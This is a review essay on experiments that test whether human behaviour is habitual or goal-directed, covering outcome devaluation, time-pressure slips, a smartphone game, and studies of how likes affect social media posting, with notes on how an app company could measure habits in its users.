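Pool and colleagues suggested that most people had formed a habit on the first day, so two more days of training changed little. They pointed out that rodents form habits quickly when rewards arrive at irregular intervals, as they did in this study. They also argued that the devaluation had worked, because at every site the average rating of the devalued snack fell more than that of the other snack.

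In a further exploratory analysis of 199 people who had completed questionnaires, extra training did seem to produce habits in those with low anxiety and worry. The more anxious people were insensitive to the outcome after one day of training.

### Money in place of snacks

The drop in average ratings served as a manipulation check, a separate measure of whether an experimental change worked. But the average can drop even when the change fails for many people. Suppose ten people rate a snack at 4 on a scale from −5 to 5. After they have eaten their fill, six rate it at −4 and the other four still rate it at 4. The average has fallen from 4 to −0.8, but four of the ten want the snack as much as before, so if they keep pressing, they are pursuing something they want.

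Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that this happened in the snack experiments. They give several reasons why someone who has just eaten a bowl of M&Ms might press for more. The person can save the snacks for later, may think a high total counts as good performance, or may press out of boredom. The person may also have stopped eating before they were full, out of embarrassment or to get the session over with. In a related experiment, smokers who had smoked their fill kept working for cigarettes, knowing they would want them later.

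Filling up on one snack can also make the other less appealing. A person who has lost interest in both will press equally for each, and will look insensitive to the outcome even though their pressing depends on how much they want each snack.

To avoid these problems, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money. Students at the University of Málaga pressed keys to collect diamonds and gold bars, which at first were worth the same amount of money. Each student was paid between €5 and €15, depending on what they collected. One group did two blocks of training in one day, and the other did twelve blocks over three days. Before the devaluation, the students gave ratings to show which pattern they thought led to which treasure. The team excluded the 16 students, out of 123, who had failed to learn this, which left 55 in the one-day group and 52 in the three-day group.

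A message then announced a crisis and warned that collecting one of the treasures would now reduce the student's money. This made that treasure harmful rather than just less attractive, while the other treasure kept its value. The students rated how pleasant they found each treasure, then took a test without rewards or time pressure.

As the team had predicted, extra training did not make students less sensitive to the devaluation. Both groups mostly stopped pressing for the treasure that would cost them money and kept pressing for the other. But the evidence against a training effect was weak, favoring the model without one by a factor of only 1.62, so a small effect remains possible.

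The team had also predicted that all the students would fall into a single, goal-directed cluster, but the best model again had two. This time the outcome-sensitive cluster was the larger one, with 71 of the 107 students. Even among the other 36, most scores were above zero, and a third of the students had an adaptation index above 0.5. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suggest calling the clusters "high" and "low" sensitivity, because the second doesn't consist of people who ignored the outcome.

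The outcome-sensitive cluster included 31 of the 55 students with one day of training (56%) and 40 of the 52 with three days (77%). If practice had built habits that showed up in this test, the share should have been smaller after three days. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think the students with more practice knew the task better and were less confused by the announcement.

The team measured how well the devaluation had worked for each student by subtracting the rating of the devalued treasure from that of the valued one. This difference correlated with the adaptation index at 0.32. Students who rated the two treasures more alike tended to change their pressing less, so the behavior that looked most habitual came disproportionately from students for whom the devalued treasure had lost less value.

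The team found the same pattern when it reanalyzed the data of Pool and colleagues and of a later brain-scanning study by Gera and colleagues, in which most people had also fallen into an outcome-insensitive cluster. Changes in pleasantness correlated with changes in pressing at 0.20 in the first dataset and 0.28 in the second. Changes in hunger did not correlate significantly with pressing in either, plausibly because a person can be full and still want to take the chocolate home.

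These correlations support the criticism but don't account for everyone who kept pressing. A correlation of 0.32 explains about a tenth of the variation in people's ranks, and one of 0.20 explains only 4%. The true relationship could be stronger, because a single pleasantness rating is a rough measure of what someone wants. The team also hadn't planned these analyses in advance. Inattentive students might both rate and press carelessly, which would produce a correlation even if the rating had no influence on the pressing, though careless pressing isn't habit either.

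The index has another weakness, which Vázquez-Millán and colleagues noticed in their own data. Suppose a student presses only 0.2 times a second during training, then completely stops pressing for the devalued treasure. If the student's pressing for the valued treasure stays the same, the index can be no higher than 0.2. The model will probably put this student in the outcome-insensitive cluster, even though the student responded to the devaluation as fully as possible.

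The experiment can't show that snacks caused the earlier results, because it had no comparison group that ate snacks instead of receiving the announcement. Telling people that gold now costs them money may also encourage them to think about what they are doing. If so, some students may have formed habits but easily overruled them.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues still make the better case about the 212 people in the snack study. If one day of practice had created habits, three days should have made them stronger, unless they were already at full strength, which is implausible after two eight-minute sessions. The team also found no link between anxiety and apparent habit. The money experiment doesn't settle whether some people form weak habits in a day, but the persistent pressing in the snack studies is poor evidence that they do.

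### Habits under time pressure

In the snack and money tests, people had plenty of time to stop themselves, but Hardwick and colleagues (2019) took that time away. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes their experiment, in which participants learned to press one of four keys for each of four images. One group practiced for about 4,000 trials over four days, and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the images, and everyone learned the new arrangement.

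In the test, participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the last one. The experimenters controlled how long people had to prepare by varying how long before that tone the image appeared. With little time, people who had practiced for four days pressed the old key more often than those with little practice. With more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. Apparently, people still had the practiced response but suppressed it when they had time.

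Several teams have replicated the main finding that people revert to old responses under time pressure. Participants in the slower tests may have formed habits but overruled them, which would explain why those tests failed to detect habits.

However, no outcome loses its value in this experiment. Participants want to press the correct key throughout, and only which key is correct changes. Suppose the transit company moves the departures button from the bottom of the screen to the top. Ines, late for her train, taps the bottom out of habit. She wants the departure times as much as ever. Her slip shows a practiced link between the screen and a thumb movement, which is different from continuing to seek a result she no longer wants.

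In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both kinds of change after the same training. Over six days and 1,440 trials, participants helped a character called Sam contact four organizations by phone or bike. Each organization let Sam either meet people or spend time in nature. Twenty-nine participants then learned that Sam was now bored with one of these outcomes, so they should stop contacting the organizations that led to it. Another 28 learned that two organizations now preferred the other method of contact. In both tests, participants had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

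Time pressure had a large effect when the method of contact had changed. With less than half a second to prepare, participants were right on 64% of the changed trials and 89% of the unchanged ones. Old responses fell by 19 percentage points when participants had slightly more time, and by 28 points when they had the most time.

Devaluation produced a much weaker pattern. Even with less than half a second to respond, participants held back on about 83% of trials for the outcome that Sam no longer wanted. Responses for that outcome rose slightly as people got more time. When Rafei and colleagues adjusted for how often people responded for the valued outcome, they found a small improvement with time, far smaller than in the other test.

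Holding back a response may be easier than replacing it with another. Rafei and colleagues cite an experiment by Du and Haith that found much stronger signs of habit when people had to switch responses than when they had to withhold them. Du and Haith did find that long practice made withholding harder, but only for associations people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. Phone habits may also have years of practice behind them, so experiments with only a few days of training could underestimate how hard they are to stop.

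Rafei and colleagues' devaluation test also depended on memory. Participants correctly answered 93% of questions about which organization led to which outcome before training, but only 79% by the final session, and the team had to remind them before the test. Participants with poorer knowledge tended to distinguish less between the valued and devalued outcomes, though this correlation was significant only after the team excluded two people who had apparently done the opposite of what the instructions required. Some apparent habits may therefore be failures to remember what an action is for. Because everyone had six days of practice, the study can't show how much of either effect came from practice.

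*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) did find an effect of long practice, in a computer task where people chose between the arms of a maze. The effect weakened when participants no longer had to keep switching between plans. This fits the idea that people overrule their habits more easily when nothing else demands their attention.

### Slips without a habit

Eike Buabang and colleagues have proposed that slips under time pressure may be goal-directed. In this account, a person who presses the old key is trying to get the right result but recalls outdated information about which key produces it. Köster (2021) presented the work in *Are Action Slips Goal-Directed after All?* and reported supporting evidence from a new experimental task.

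For Ines, this would mean that her thumb went to the bottom of the screen because she wanted the departures and briefly remembered the button as being there. In the habit account, the sight of the screen triggered the movement directly. Both accounts predict the same tap, and both predict that she will do better with more time.

One way to tell habits from other slips is to ask people which result they were aiming for. A person who gives the well-practiced response while naming the wrong goal can't have worked out the response from that goal. Critics reanalyzed Buabang and colleagues' data and found such cases, which they took as strong evidence of habits. Their argument is persuasive for those responses, but it doesn't show that every slip is a habit. This comparison is impossible in a log, because logs don't record what goal a user had in mind.

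### What a fast tap can show

Engineers can measure the time between a screen appearing and a tap, and it is tempting to treat short times as a sign of habit. Keramati and colleagues' model explains why this might work. In the model, the habit system stores an estimate of what each action is worth and can respond almost immediately. The goal-directed system works out the consequences, which is more accurate but takes time. A person should therefore deliberate about an action only if

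expected gain from knowing its true value > average reward per second × seconds of deliberation

If deliberating takes half a second and the person has been earning about two points per second, they give up about one point by deliberating. This is worthwhile if past experience leaves doubt about which action is best and resolving it would gain three points on average. After hundreds of repetitions with the same result, the expected gain may be only a tenth of a point, so the person should act on the stored estimate.

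The model also explains why some practiced behavior stays goal-directed. When two options are about equally good, the estimates of their value overlap, so it remains worth checking which is better, even after long training. De Wit and colleagues cite an experiment in which rats that could choose between two responses during training stayed sensitive to devaluation after extensive practice. If people are similar, opening an app may become habitual more easily than choosing among several appealing videos inside it, but neither the model nor the rat experiment can establish that for a real feed.

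But a fast response doesn't have to come from the habit system. In the model, deliberation takes a fixed time for each option considered, so users should tap a single large button faster than they choose from a page of ten thumbnails, whether or not they have a habit.

Skill also makes people faster, so they can speed up with practice and still care about the outcome. During Rafei and colleagues' training for the devaluation test, response times fell by about 10 milliseconds per session. When an outcome lost its value, most of these participants stopped responding for it, even under time pressure. In the money experiment, students with three days of training pressed faster overall than students with one day, and a larger share of the three-day group was outcome-sensitive.

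Different speed-based measures also identify different people as habitual. Some researchers count how often people give the old response under time pressure, while others measure how much people slow down when they have to respond differently from before. Rafei and colleagues cite a study that used both measures on the same participants and found no correlation between them. Engineers would therefore label different users as habitual depending on which measure they chose as a habit score.

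A log also lacks the control over preparation time that makes the laboratory results informative. Hardwick and colleagues decided when each image appeared, so they knew how long a participant had to prepare. Ines may tap the button a fifth of a second after the screen loads because she had already decided on the stairs that she needed the departure times. Karl's habitual tap could be slow because he was pouring coffee.

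Response speed would be more informative after a sudden change of layout. If users often tapped the button's old position when they responded quickly but rarely when they responded slowly, that would suggest a practiced response that they could override. The company could then reasonably discount those taps as evidence of interest in whatever now occupied that position, but it would still not know whether the users wanted what the button used to open.

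To learn that, the company would need a case in which the result had lost its value, and it would have to check this for each person. The summer closure of the railway line leaves the app with no trains to report, but Ines might still open it to see whether the line has reopened early or where the replacement bus stops. An analyst who assumed the closure had made the departures screen worthless to everyone would count her as habitual, just as an experimenter might misclassify someone who was saving M&Ms for later. Her continued taps would be evidence of a habit only if she no longer wanted anything the screen could show her, and the company would probably have to ask her to find that out.

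## A devaluation test in an everyday phone app

In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg ran a devaluation test outside the laboratory, using a game that participants could open on their own phones whenever they liked. After the game's reward became worthless, people who had played for longer reduced their visits by a smaller proportion. But every group stopped making most of its visits, and the heaviest users were not the most habitual.

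### The gold-hunting app

In the game, a player sends a spaceship to a planet to dig for gold, which the team later exchanged for money. Tapping the app's icon lands the ship. The player taps the lower half of the screen and then the upper half to clear a layer of ice, and a bulldozer digs up either 15 units of gold or a worthless rock. Each visit takes eight to ten seconds and has a one in three chance of yielding gold. As Anderson and Wood point out, scrolling through a feed also brings irregular rewards, which tend to build habits more readily than regular ones.

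Each visit also costs one unit of gold, so the average gain on an ordinary day is

15 × 1/3 − 1 = 4 units

The gold goes into a warehouse, which a cargo ship empties once a day. The team told players at the start that the warehouse might fill up, and that any gold they found after that would be worthless until the next day. A visit would then earn nothing and still cost one unit. The team charged for visits to discourage people from opening the game for fun, so that it could treat the remaining visits as habitual.

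The team devalued gold by filling the player's warehouse, on day 3 for 45 people with short training and on day 10 for 88 people with long training. On the player's fifth visit that day, a message said the warehouse could hold no more gold, and the player had to type a three-letter code to continue. On the day before and the day after, a similar message said the warehouse was half full, so gold was still worth collecting. The team compared how many times each person opened the game after the message on each of the three days.

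On these days, clouds hid the result of each dig from the third visit onward. Players knew from the instructions that cloudy weather didn't change their chances of finding gold. The clouds served the same purpose as the lever that delivers nothing in the rat experiments.

Players with long training would normally have seen their first unusual message in the second week, when its novelty might have affected them more. To check for this, the team sent 43 of the 88 players extra half-full messages on days 2, 3 and 4.

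Everyone put the icon in the same place on their home screen and passed a test on the rules. To stay in the study, they also had to open the game at least five times a day. The team excluded ten people who didn't, all from the long-training groups. If these people cared least about the game, excluding them could have distorted the comparison. Gera and colleagues thought this had little effect, because at most eight of the 100 people who began long training could have dropped out for reasons related to its length.

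The manipulation check came right after each message. Players entered a cave, where they had five seconds to grab piles of gold. Each tap cost 10 units and each pile was worth 15, so players gained 5 units per pile when the warehouse had room and lost 10 when it was full. Players who understood the message and wanted money should have left the gold alone on the day the warehouse was full.

### How far visits fell

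The 133 players averaged 122 visits a day, but the median was about 54. The team had planned to use a Poisson regression, a standard model for counts, but switched to a more flexible model because the visit counts varied far more than a Poisson regression allows.

The coefficients in the published regression table are on a logarithmic scale. For the short-training group, the coefficient for the full-warehouse day is −2.14, and

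e^(−2.14) ≈ 0.12

This means visits fell 88% from the day before. The coefficients for the two long-training groups come to −1.47 and −1.29, or drops of 77% and 72%. The table shows how many visits the coefficients imply for a typical player after the message.

| Group | Day before, half full | Full warehouse | Day after, half full | Drop from day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | 43 | 5 | 34 | 88% |
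| Long training | 30 | 7 | 25 | 77% |
| Long training with extra half-full days | 19 | 5 | 15 | 72% |

The drop was significantly smaller in each long-training group than in the short-training group. Visits mostly recovered the next day, so fading interest can't explain the drop itself.

However, the typical player in every group made between five and seven visits on the full day. The percentages differ largely because players with long training had been visiting less beforehand. If everyone had made about five more visits for a reason unrelated to habit, such as checking whether the cargo ship had come early, the results would look much like this table. The seven visits in one long-training group would still be slightly high.

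Gera and colleagues also expected more people to stop completely after short training than after long. They found no significant difference, and the trend went the other way. They suspect that some players with short training paid for extra visits to make sure they met the daily minimum. This could have hidden part of the training effect, but it would also mean that some visits to the full warehouse were goal-directed.

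In the cave, players took less gold on the full day than on the half-full days. The reduction was similar in all groups, which suggests that long training didn't make people worse at understanding the message. But the reduction was smaller than the team wanted. Some players later said they had thought the cave was unrelated to the warehouse, and a few had enjoyed grabbing the gold enough to pay for it. The cave is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular player understood the message. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues have since shown how much individual failures of devaluation can matter.

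*Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications*, a later project with a similar aim, reports five pilot experiments in which a total of 177 people had short or extended practice at a button-pressing game on their phones. Extended practice helped people perform the task while doing something else, which suggests it had become more automatic, but did not reliably make them less sensitive to devaluation. Each pilot had only 27 to 43 participants and could have missed a modest effect, but five pilots without a clear result are still evidence against a strong one. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, likewise concludes that the persistence of habits against people's goals "does not reliably replicate to humans in real-world contexts". The gold game remains the most lifelike positive result, but it needs a large replication.

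### Heavy use and habit

An engineer looking for habits in a log might start with the users who open the app most. Many researchers likewise treat the frequency of phone use as a direct measure of habit strength, as *Differential Effects of Short- and Long-Term Negative Affect on Smartphone Usage* notes. Anderson and Wood conclude from their surveys of posting that frequent use is largely habitual. They also cite a monthlong study in which students who repeatedly used a new sports app reported that opening it became more automatic.

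In the gold game, heavier users were better at stopping. The team measured this with an index for each player:

adaptation index = (√valued − √devalued) / (√valued + √devalued)

Here "valued" is the player's average number of visits on the two half-full days, and "devalued" is the number on the full day. The square roots reduce the influence of players with hundreds of visits. A player who drops from 36 visits to 4 scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A player who stops completely scores 1, and one who visits as often as before scores 0.

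The quarter of players who visited most on the day before the devaluation scored higher than the quarter who visited least, regardless of how long they had trained. Players who made more visits in one sitting also scored higher, especially if they had many sittings a day. Gera and colleagues suggest that these players were more motivated, and that this also helped them stop when visiting was no longer worthwhile.

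Part of this result may come from how the index is calculated. Suppose Ines visits 100 times on ordinary days and Karl visits 4 times, and each makes two pointless visits on the full day. Ines then scores 0.75 and Karl 0.17. Gera and colleagues warn that the index and the measures of use share some data.

Another problem is that the index did not separate the training groups. It averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, so an analysis that counts each player equally shows no effect of practice. The team had also planned correlations among only the players with long training, and in these neither first-day visits nor average daily visits significantly predicted the index.

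The finding that heavy users are more goal-directed is therefore uncertain, and the arithmetic could even obscure habit in some of them. But none of these analyses found that heavy use went with habit. A habit score based on visit counts would have been highest for many of the players who cut their visits by the largest share when the gold lost its value.

Anderson and Wood's surveys asked how automatic posting felt, while the gold game tested whether people kept opening an app when they had nothing to gain. Someone can open an app without thinking and still stop when there is no reason to open it. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* found that laboratory tests of habit had no common underlying factor and were only weakly related to the habits people reported. *Impulsivity and compulsivity are differentially associated with automaticity and routine* concluded from questionnaires that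 frequency is important but not sufficient for forming a habit.

This matters for how a company interprets the behavior of its most valuable users. Anderson and Wood found that the share of Americans who used Facebook, Twitter or Instagram several times a day correlated at 0.71 with the site's US advertising revenue. They offer habit as one explanation, but a site that people have good reasons to visit several times a day would also earn more from advertising.

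### Model-free learning as a stand-in for habit

Some researchers try to measure habit without devaluing anything by fitting a mathematical model of learning to people's choices. A "model-free" learner, like the habit system in Keramati and colleagues' model, relies on a stored score for each action. It raises the score when a reward follows. A "model-based" learner, like the goal-directed system in that model, works out where each action leads. Many researchers therefore treat the two kinds of learning as stand-ins for habit and goal-directed control.

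After the gold game, players did a computer task that psychologists commonly use to distinguish these kinds of learning. On each round they first chose between two actions, each of which led to its usual second screen 70% of the time and to the other 30%. On the second screen they chose again and could win a reward.

Suppose Ines chooses the left action, which usually leads to a blue screen. This time it leads to a red screen, where she wins. A model-free learner would become more likely to choose left again, because a win followed it. A model-based learner would become more likely to choose right, because that action usually leads to the red screen. Over many rounds, a person's choices show how much they rely on each strategy.

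The players who relied most on model-free learning gave up more of their visits to the full warehouse. If model-free learning were a good stand-in for habit, they should have kept visiting. Model-based learning was not significantly related to the index. Gera and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked model-based learning to goal-directed behavior but also found no link between model-free learning and habit.

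The team again tentatively points to motivation. Keen players may have adapted quickly to the full warehouse and also favored the simpler strategy in the computer task. The analysis was exploratory, departed from the registered plan, and relied on the index that had failed to separate the training groups, so it is far too weak to show that model-free learners are especially goal-directed. But together with the earlier studies, it gives engineers good reason not to fit such a model to clicks and call the model-free part "habit", since a user whose clicks closely follow recent rewards may simply want the rewards.

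### When an app stops working

An outage may look like an unplanned devaluation test. On October 4, 2021, all of Facebook's apps stopped working for about six hours. In *Changes in smartphone app use during the global Facebook outage*, Metzger reports data from 400 phones monitored by the research company Murmuras. Compared with evenings in the previous working week, time on Instagram fell by 83% and time on WhatsApp by 62%. People still spent more time in WhatsApp, which was offline, than in Telegram, Signal and text messages combined.

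Time on Instagram fell by 28% compared with a week earlier, but sessions fell by only 14% (Chan, 2021, *Time Spent in Rival Apps Grew Up to 23%*). These figures, from the analytics company Sensor Tower, cover the whole day, including the hours when the apps worked. The smaller fall in sessions would fit with many people opening the app while it wasn't working and closing it again.

The outage changed the link between opening WhatsApp and getting messages, as in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, but it didn't devalue the messages. People still wanted them, and opening the app was an obvious way to check whether it was working again. Many users also discovered the change by opening the app, and a devaluation test has to prevent that kind of new learning.

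Facebook reportedly once broke its own Android app to see whether people would stay. According to The Independent's *Facebook app was intentionally broken but users still kept visiting social network*, which relays a report by the technology site The Information, people kept using Facebook through its slower mobile website. They gave up their practiced tap and found another way to get what they wanted, which is typical of goal-directed behavior, even though a headline about users who keep coming back suggests habit.

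### A devaluation day for a photo feed

A company could run a more careful version of the gold experiment on a real feed. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

A photo-sharing company wants to know how often people open its app out of habit. It recruits 2,000 volunteers who say they use the app mainly to see new photos from people they follow. It tells them that it may hold back new photos until the next morning on some days in the coming month, but doesn't say which days. It also turns off their alerts on test days, because pausing new photos would otherwise remove some of the cues along with the reward.

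On a Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, each volunteer sees a notice the first time they open the app after 10 a.m. and types a short code to dismiss it. The notice says that new photos will arrive as normal, except that on Wednesday a randomly chosen half of the volunteers read that none will arrive until 5 a.m. the next day. The company counts how often volunteers open the app after dismissing the notice.

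| Group (invented numbers) | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos paused on Wednesday | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Photos as normal on all three days | 10 | 10 | 10 |

An analyst might conclude that four in ten openings are habitual, since they continue when there is nothing new to see. But the company has also asked each volunteer when new photos will next appear, and whether they might open the app for anything else that day. Of the 1,000 people whose photos it paused, 700 understood the notice and had no other reason to open the app. Their openings fell from 10 to 1.9. The other 300 had misread the notice or wanted something else, such as a message from a friend, and their openings fell only to 8.9. The average for the whole group is

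0.7 × 1.9 + 0.3 × 8.9 = 4.0

Two-thirds of Wednesday's openings came from the 300 people for whom the devaluation had failed. Among the 700 for whom it had worked, openings fell to 19% of their usual number, and some of those could have been out of curiosity.

People who read notices carefully may differ from those who don't, so the company should compare the 700 with volunteers in the other group who also understood their notice and had no other plans for the app. It also has to choose when to question the volunteers. Asking right after the notice may prompt them to think about their next tap, while asking in the evening gives them time to invent reasons for what they did.

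The result would describe the group better than it describes any one person. If Karl opens the app twice on Wednesday instead of his usual three times, nobody can tell from that one day whether he has a habit or was less busy. More test days would help, but Karl would also learn to watch for the notices.

### What would go wrong in a live product

The gold game offered one reward for one short sequence of taps. Gera and colleagues think this may have helped them find an effect, because rats that learn more than one rewarded action often don't form habits. A real photo app also offers messages, comments, events and a way to pass the time in a queue. Pausing new photos leaves those other rewards in place, and removing every reward would amount to an outage. A chatbot is harder to test because people bring it a different request each time. Its developer could pause a single feature, such as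 image generation, and count only the attempts to use that feature.

Some users will open the app to see whether the photos are back. Giving a firm return time in the notice should reduce this, but people don't always believe such notices. The gold game also charged players one unit for every visit, which a photo app could hardly do. Even with that charge, players could check out of curiosity and lose little, since a single find was worth 15 units.

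A volunteer who opens the app on Wednesday sees Tuesday's photos again and learns that opening it is pointless. The gold game could hide its results behind clouds on all three days, but a photo app that hid its photos on the ordinary days would remove the reward it was supposed to leave in place. The first opening after the notice is the best evidence, because it comes before the volunteer learns that opening the app is pointless. The company should therefore report separately how many people opened the app at least once, although in the gold game this measure showed no effect of training.

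The company also can't tell how often each person sees the cue. Gera and colleagues fixed the position of their icon but didn't know how often players saw it. Someone who leaves their phone in a bag all Wednesday may not open the app out of habit because they never saw the cue. Random assignment should balance such differences between large groups, but it can't correct an individual user's label.

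The test could also change the behavior it measures. In *Drivers of Digital Attention*, Aridor (2022) shut off Instagram or YouTube on participants' phones. After the restriction ended, the people who had lost Instagram used it less than before. A one-day pause in new photos is much milder, but repeated pauses might weaken a habit, so a company that earns money from viewing time may be reluctant to run the test.

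Users should agree to any such test in advance, because the company is withholding something they value. Players of the gold game knew they were in an experiment and that the warehouse could fill up. Asking for consent could make the test underestimate habit, since volunteers who expect a pause may pay more attention to their behavior and stop more easily than ordinary users would. The company should also let users end the pause whenever they like. Anyone who does so still wants the photos, so their openings that day should not count as evidence of habit.

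## Whether frequent posters respond to likes

A company can also look for habits without withholding anything from its users, because the rewards of posting already vary. One photo gets three likes and the next gets forty. People who post to get likes should post again sooner after a well-received post, while likes should have little effect on how soon habitual posters post again.

Suppose Ines and Karl both post photos of old railway stations, Ines about twice a week and Karl twice a day. When one of Ines's photos does well, she goes out the next morning to take another. Karl posts at breakfast and at lunch, whether his last photo got forty likes or none. Researchers can look for this difference in existing records with a regression:

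log(time to next post) = a + b × likes + c × habit + d × likes × habit

Here "likes" is the number on the previous post, and "habit" is a score for how habitual the person's posting is. Both are in standard deviations from the average, so a person with an average habit scores 0. The effect of likes on the wait is then

b + d × habit

The effect of likes should be negative for someone with a weak habit, because likes shorten the wait before the next post. A positive d moves the effect toward zero as habits get stronger. If b is −0.2 and d is 0.2, the effect is −0.4 for someone one standard deviation below the average habit, which makes the wait about a third shorter. For someone one standard deviation above the average, the effect is zero.

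### Posting and the rate of likes

Rats press a lever faster when it pays out at a higher rate. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether people's posting follows the same rule. In their model, someone who posts after a wait of τ gets

net reward = likes − C/τ − R × τ

The term C/τ is the effort of posting, which is greater when posts follow each other quickly. R is the rate of likes the person has come to expect, so R × τ is what they miss by waiting. The two costs together are smallest when

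τ = √(C/R)

If C is 36 and Ines expects 4 likes a day, her best wait is √(36/4) = 3 days. If she comes to expect 9 likes a day, it falls to 2 days. After each post, the model adjusts R by a fixed fraction of the net reward.

Lindström and colleagues fitted this model to more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. For about 70% of the Instagram users, the model described the timing of posts better than a model without learning. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, a difference of roughly eight hours, when their expected rate of likes was high rather than low. Forum users waited 8% to 18% less.

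The model's estimate of the expected rate depends partly on earlier waits, because an unusually long wait lowers the net reward. Someone who posts more in some months than others for reasons unrelated to likes could therefore seem to be responding to them. But in a separate analysis, likes improved predictions of the next wait even after earlier waits were taken into account.

The team also ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute online session. The experimenters controlled the likes, which appeared to come from other participants. Each post got between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other, and the order varied between participants. Participants waited 10.9% longer between posts when likes were scarce. This is good evidence that likes can cause people to post sooner, but the session was too short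 for anyone to form a habit of using the site.

### Adding habit to the model

In *Social Motivations’ Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior* (2023), Anderson and Wood asked whether likes affect frequent and infrequent posters in the same way. They began with Lindström and colleagues' Instagram data. To avoid professional accounts and bought likes, they excluded 264 users who averaged more than 1,000 likes per post, leaving 1,836 users and 1,430,360 posts. They used posting frequency as a stand-in for habit and found that likes shortened the wait before the next post mainly for infrequent posters.

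The interaction was statistically significant but tiny, with an effect size (Cohen's f²) of 0.005. This means that the variation it explained was about half a percent of the variation the whole model left unexplained. Frequent posters also have short waits between posts by definition, so the measure of habit overlapped with the outcome. And the data contained only the total likes on each post, some of which may have arrived after the next post.

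To avoid these problems, Anderson and Wood observed 121 Facebook users for a week. Each participant accepted a blank profile as a friend, and research assistants used it to check for new posts and reactions about every fifteen minutes between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. They recorded 1,907 posts. Participants also filled in a 12-item questionnaire on how habitual their posting was, including whether they posted without thinking.

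The interaction between positive reactions and habit was 0.31, with an f² of 0.018. For someone whose habit score was typical of people who posted twice a week, the effect of reactions was −0.34, meaning that about eight more reactions went with a 29% shorter wait. For someone whose score was typical of daily posters, the effect was 0.13, not significantly different from zero.

Anderson and Wood checked whether the habitual posters had stopped caring about feedback. Participants rated how much feedback on their posts mattered to them, and those with stronger habits on the questionnaire gave slightly higher ratings. Past posting frequency was unrelated to the ratings. The habitual posters also predicted, at least as much as the others did, that they would post more after positive feedback. However, the average rating was only 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 9, so many participants may not have cared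 much about feedback to begin with.

Anderson's 2024 dissertation, *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, moved the test to Twitter. Its first study tracked 400 users for two weeks and compared the rewards on each post with what the user typically received, since ten likes could please one person and disappoint another. Less frequent posters changed their posting rate when rewards differed more from their usual level, while highly frequent posters did not.

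A second study with 320 people tested scrolling, which is closer to the viewing data that recommenders use. Less habitual scrollers were more likely to linger on an especially interesting tweet, while how interesting a tweet was had relatively little influence on habitual scrollers. If the same holds in ordinary feeds, a habitual scroller's viewing time gives a recommender less information about which posts are worth showing.

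### How firm is the Facebook result?

The Facebook result weakened when Anderson and Wood changed the measures. When they replaced the questionnaire with past posting frequency, the interaction was still significant at 0.26, but the effect of reactions on infrequent posters fell to −0.18 and was no longer clearly different from zero. When they used comments instead of reactions, the interaction was significant with the questionnaire but not with past frequency. Adding up reactions over the previous two posts gave similar results to the main analysis. When they added up reactions over the previous five posts, the interaction disappeared, and everyone seemed to post more slowly after positive feedback. Anderson and Wood attribute this to a shortage of data, since few participants posted often enough to be included.

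The study also left out 57 people who posted nothing during the week. Some of them may have stopped because their earlier posts had done badly, which is the kind of response to feedback that the study was meant to detect.

The label "strong habit" needs care too. Participants reported posting about 16 times a week on average, so a daily poster was not extreme for this group. The effect of 0.13 for "strong" habits is in fact the model's estimate for someone with an average habit score. For a person one standard deviation above the average, the model gives

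0.13 + 0.31 × 1 = 0.44

This would mean that about eight more reactions make the wait 55% longer. A habit should leave the wait unchanged, so either the straight line fits badly at that end or something besides habit is affecting the result.

One candidate is the time that likes take to arrive. Suppose each of Karl's photos collects two likes an hour for five hours. If he posts again after one hour, the last photo has two likes, and if he posts after five hours, it has ten. In an analysis that counts only the likes that arrived before the next post, higher counts will therefore go with longer waits, even if Karl never looks at his likes. Ines waits for days, so all ten likes have always arrived by the time she posts again. This bias could hide a real tendency among frequent posters to post sooner after getting likes.

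Frequent posters also have less room to speed up. If Ines cuts her wait between posts by 29%, she goes from two posts a week to 2.8. Someone who posts seven times a day and makes the same cut goes to almost ten a day. The two changes are equal on a logarithmic scale, but the second takes twenty more posts a week. Anderson and Wood reply that their habitual posters ranged from about one post a day to about seven, so nearly all of them could have posted more. That rules out a hard limit, but finding something to post may still take more effort as people post more often. A better reply is that frequent posters have plenty of room to slow down, and a goal-directed one should do so when a post gets fewer likes than usual.

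The likes in these records were not randomized either. When Ines spends a week traveling by train, she takes better photos, gets more likes and has more to post. Quick posting follows the likes, but the trip caused both. Karl photographs the same station every day, so changes in his subject are less likely to make his likes and timing vary together. Part of the difference between occasional and frequent posters could therefore come from what they have to post.

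A person can also post for reasons other than likes. Suppose Karl's sister has moved abroad and looks at his photos every day but never likes them. He would stop posting if she stopped looking, so his posting is goal-directed, but a regression on likes would classify it as a habit. Anderson and Wood's question about feedback covers some of these motives because it included comments as well as reactions, but it doesn't cover people who look without commenting or reacting.

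### An experienced poster who still cares

Even a frequent poster who cares a great deal about likes may have good reason not to react to a single post. Suppose Ines and Karl each decide how often to post by averaging the likes on all their earlier posts. Both have averaged 10 likes so far, Ines over 10 posts and Karl over 1,000. Each then posts a photo that gets 32 likes, which is 22 more than expected. The new average is

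old average + surprise / (earlier posts + 1)

The same surprise raises Ines's average from 10 to 12 (10 + 22/11) and Karl's from 10 to about 10.02 (10 + 22/1,001).

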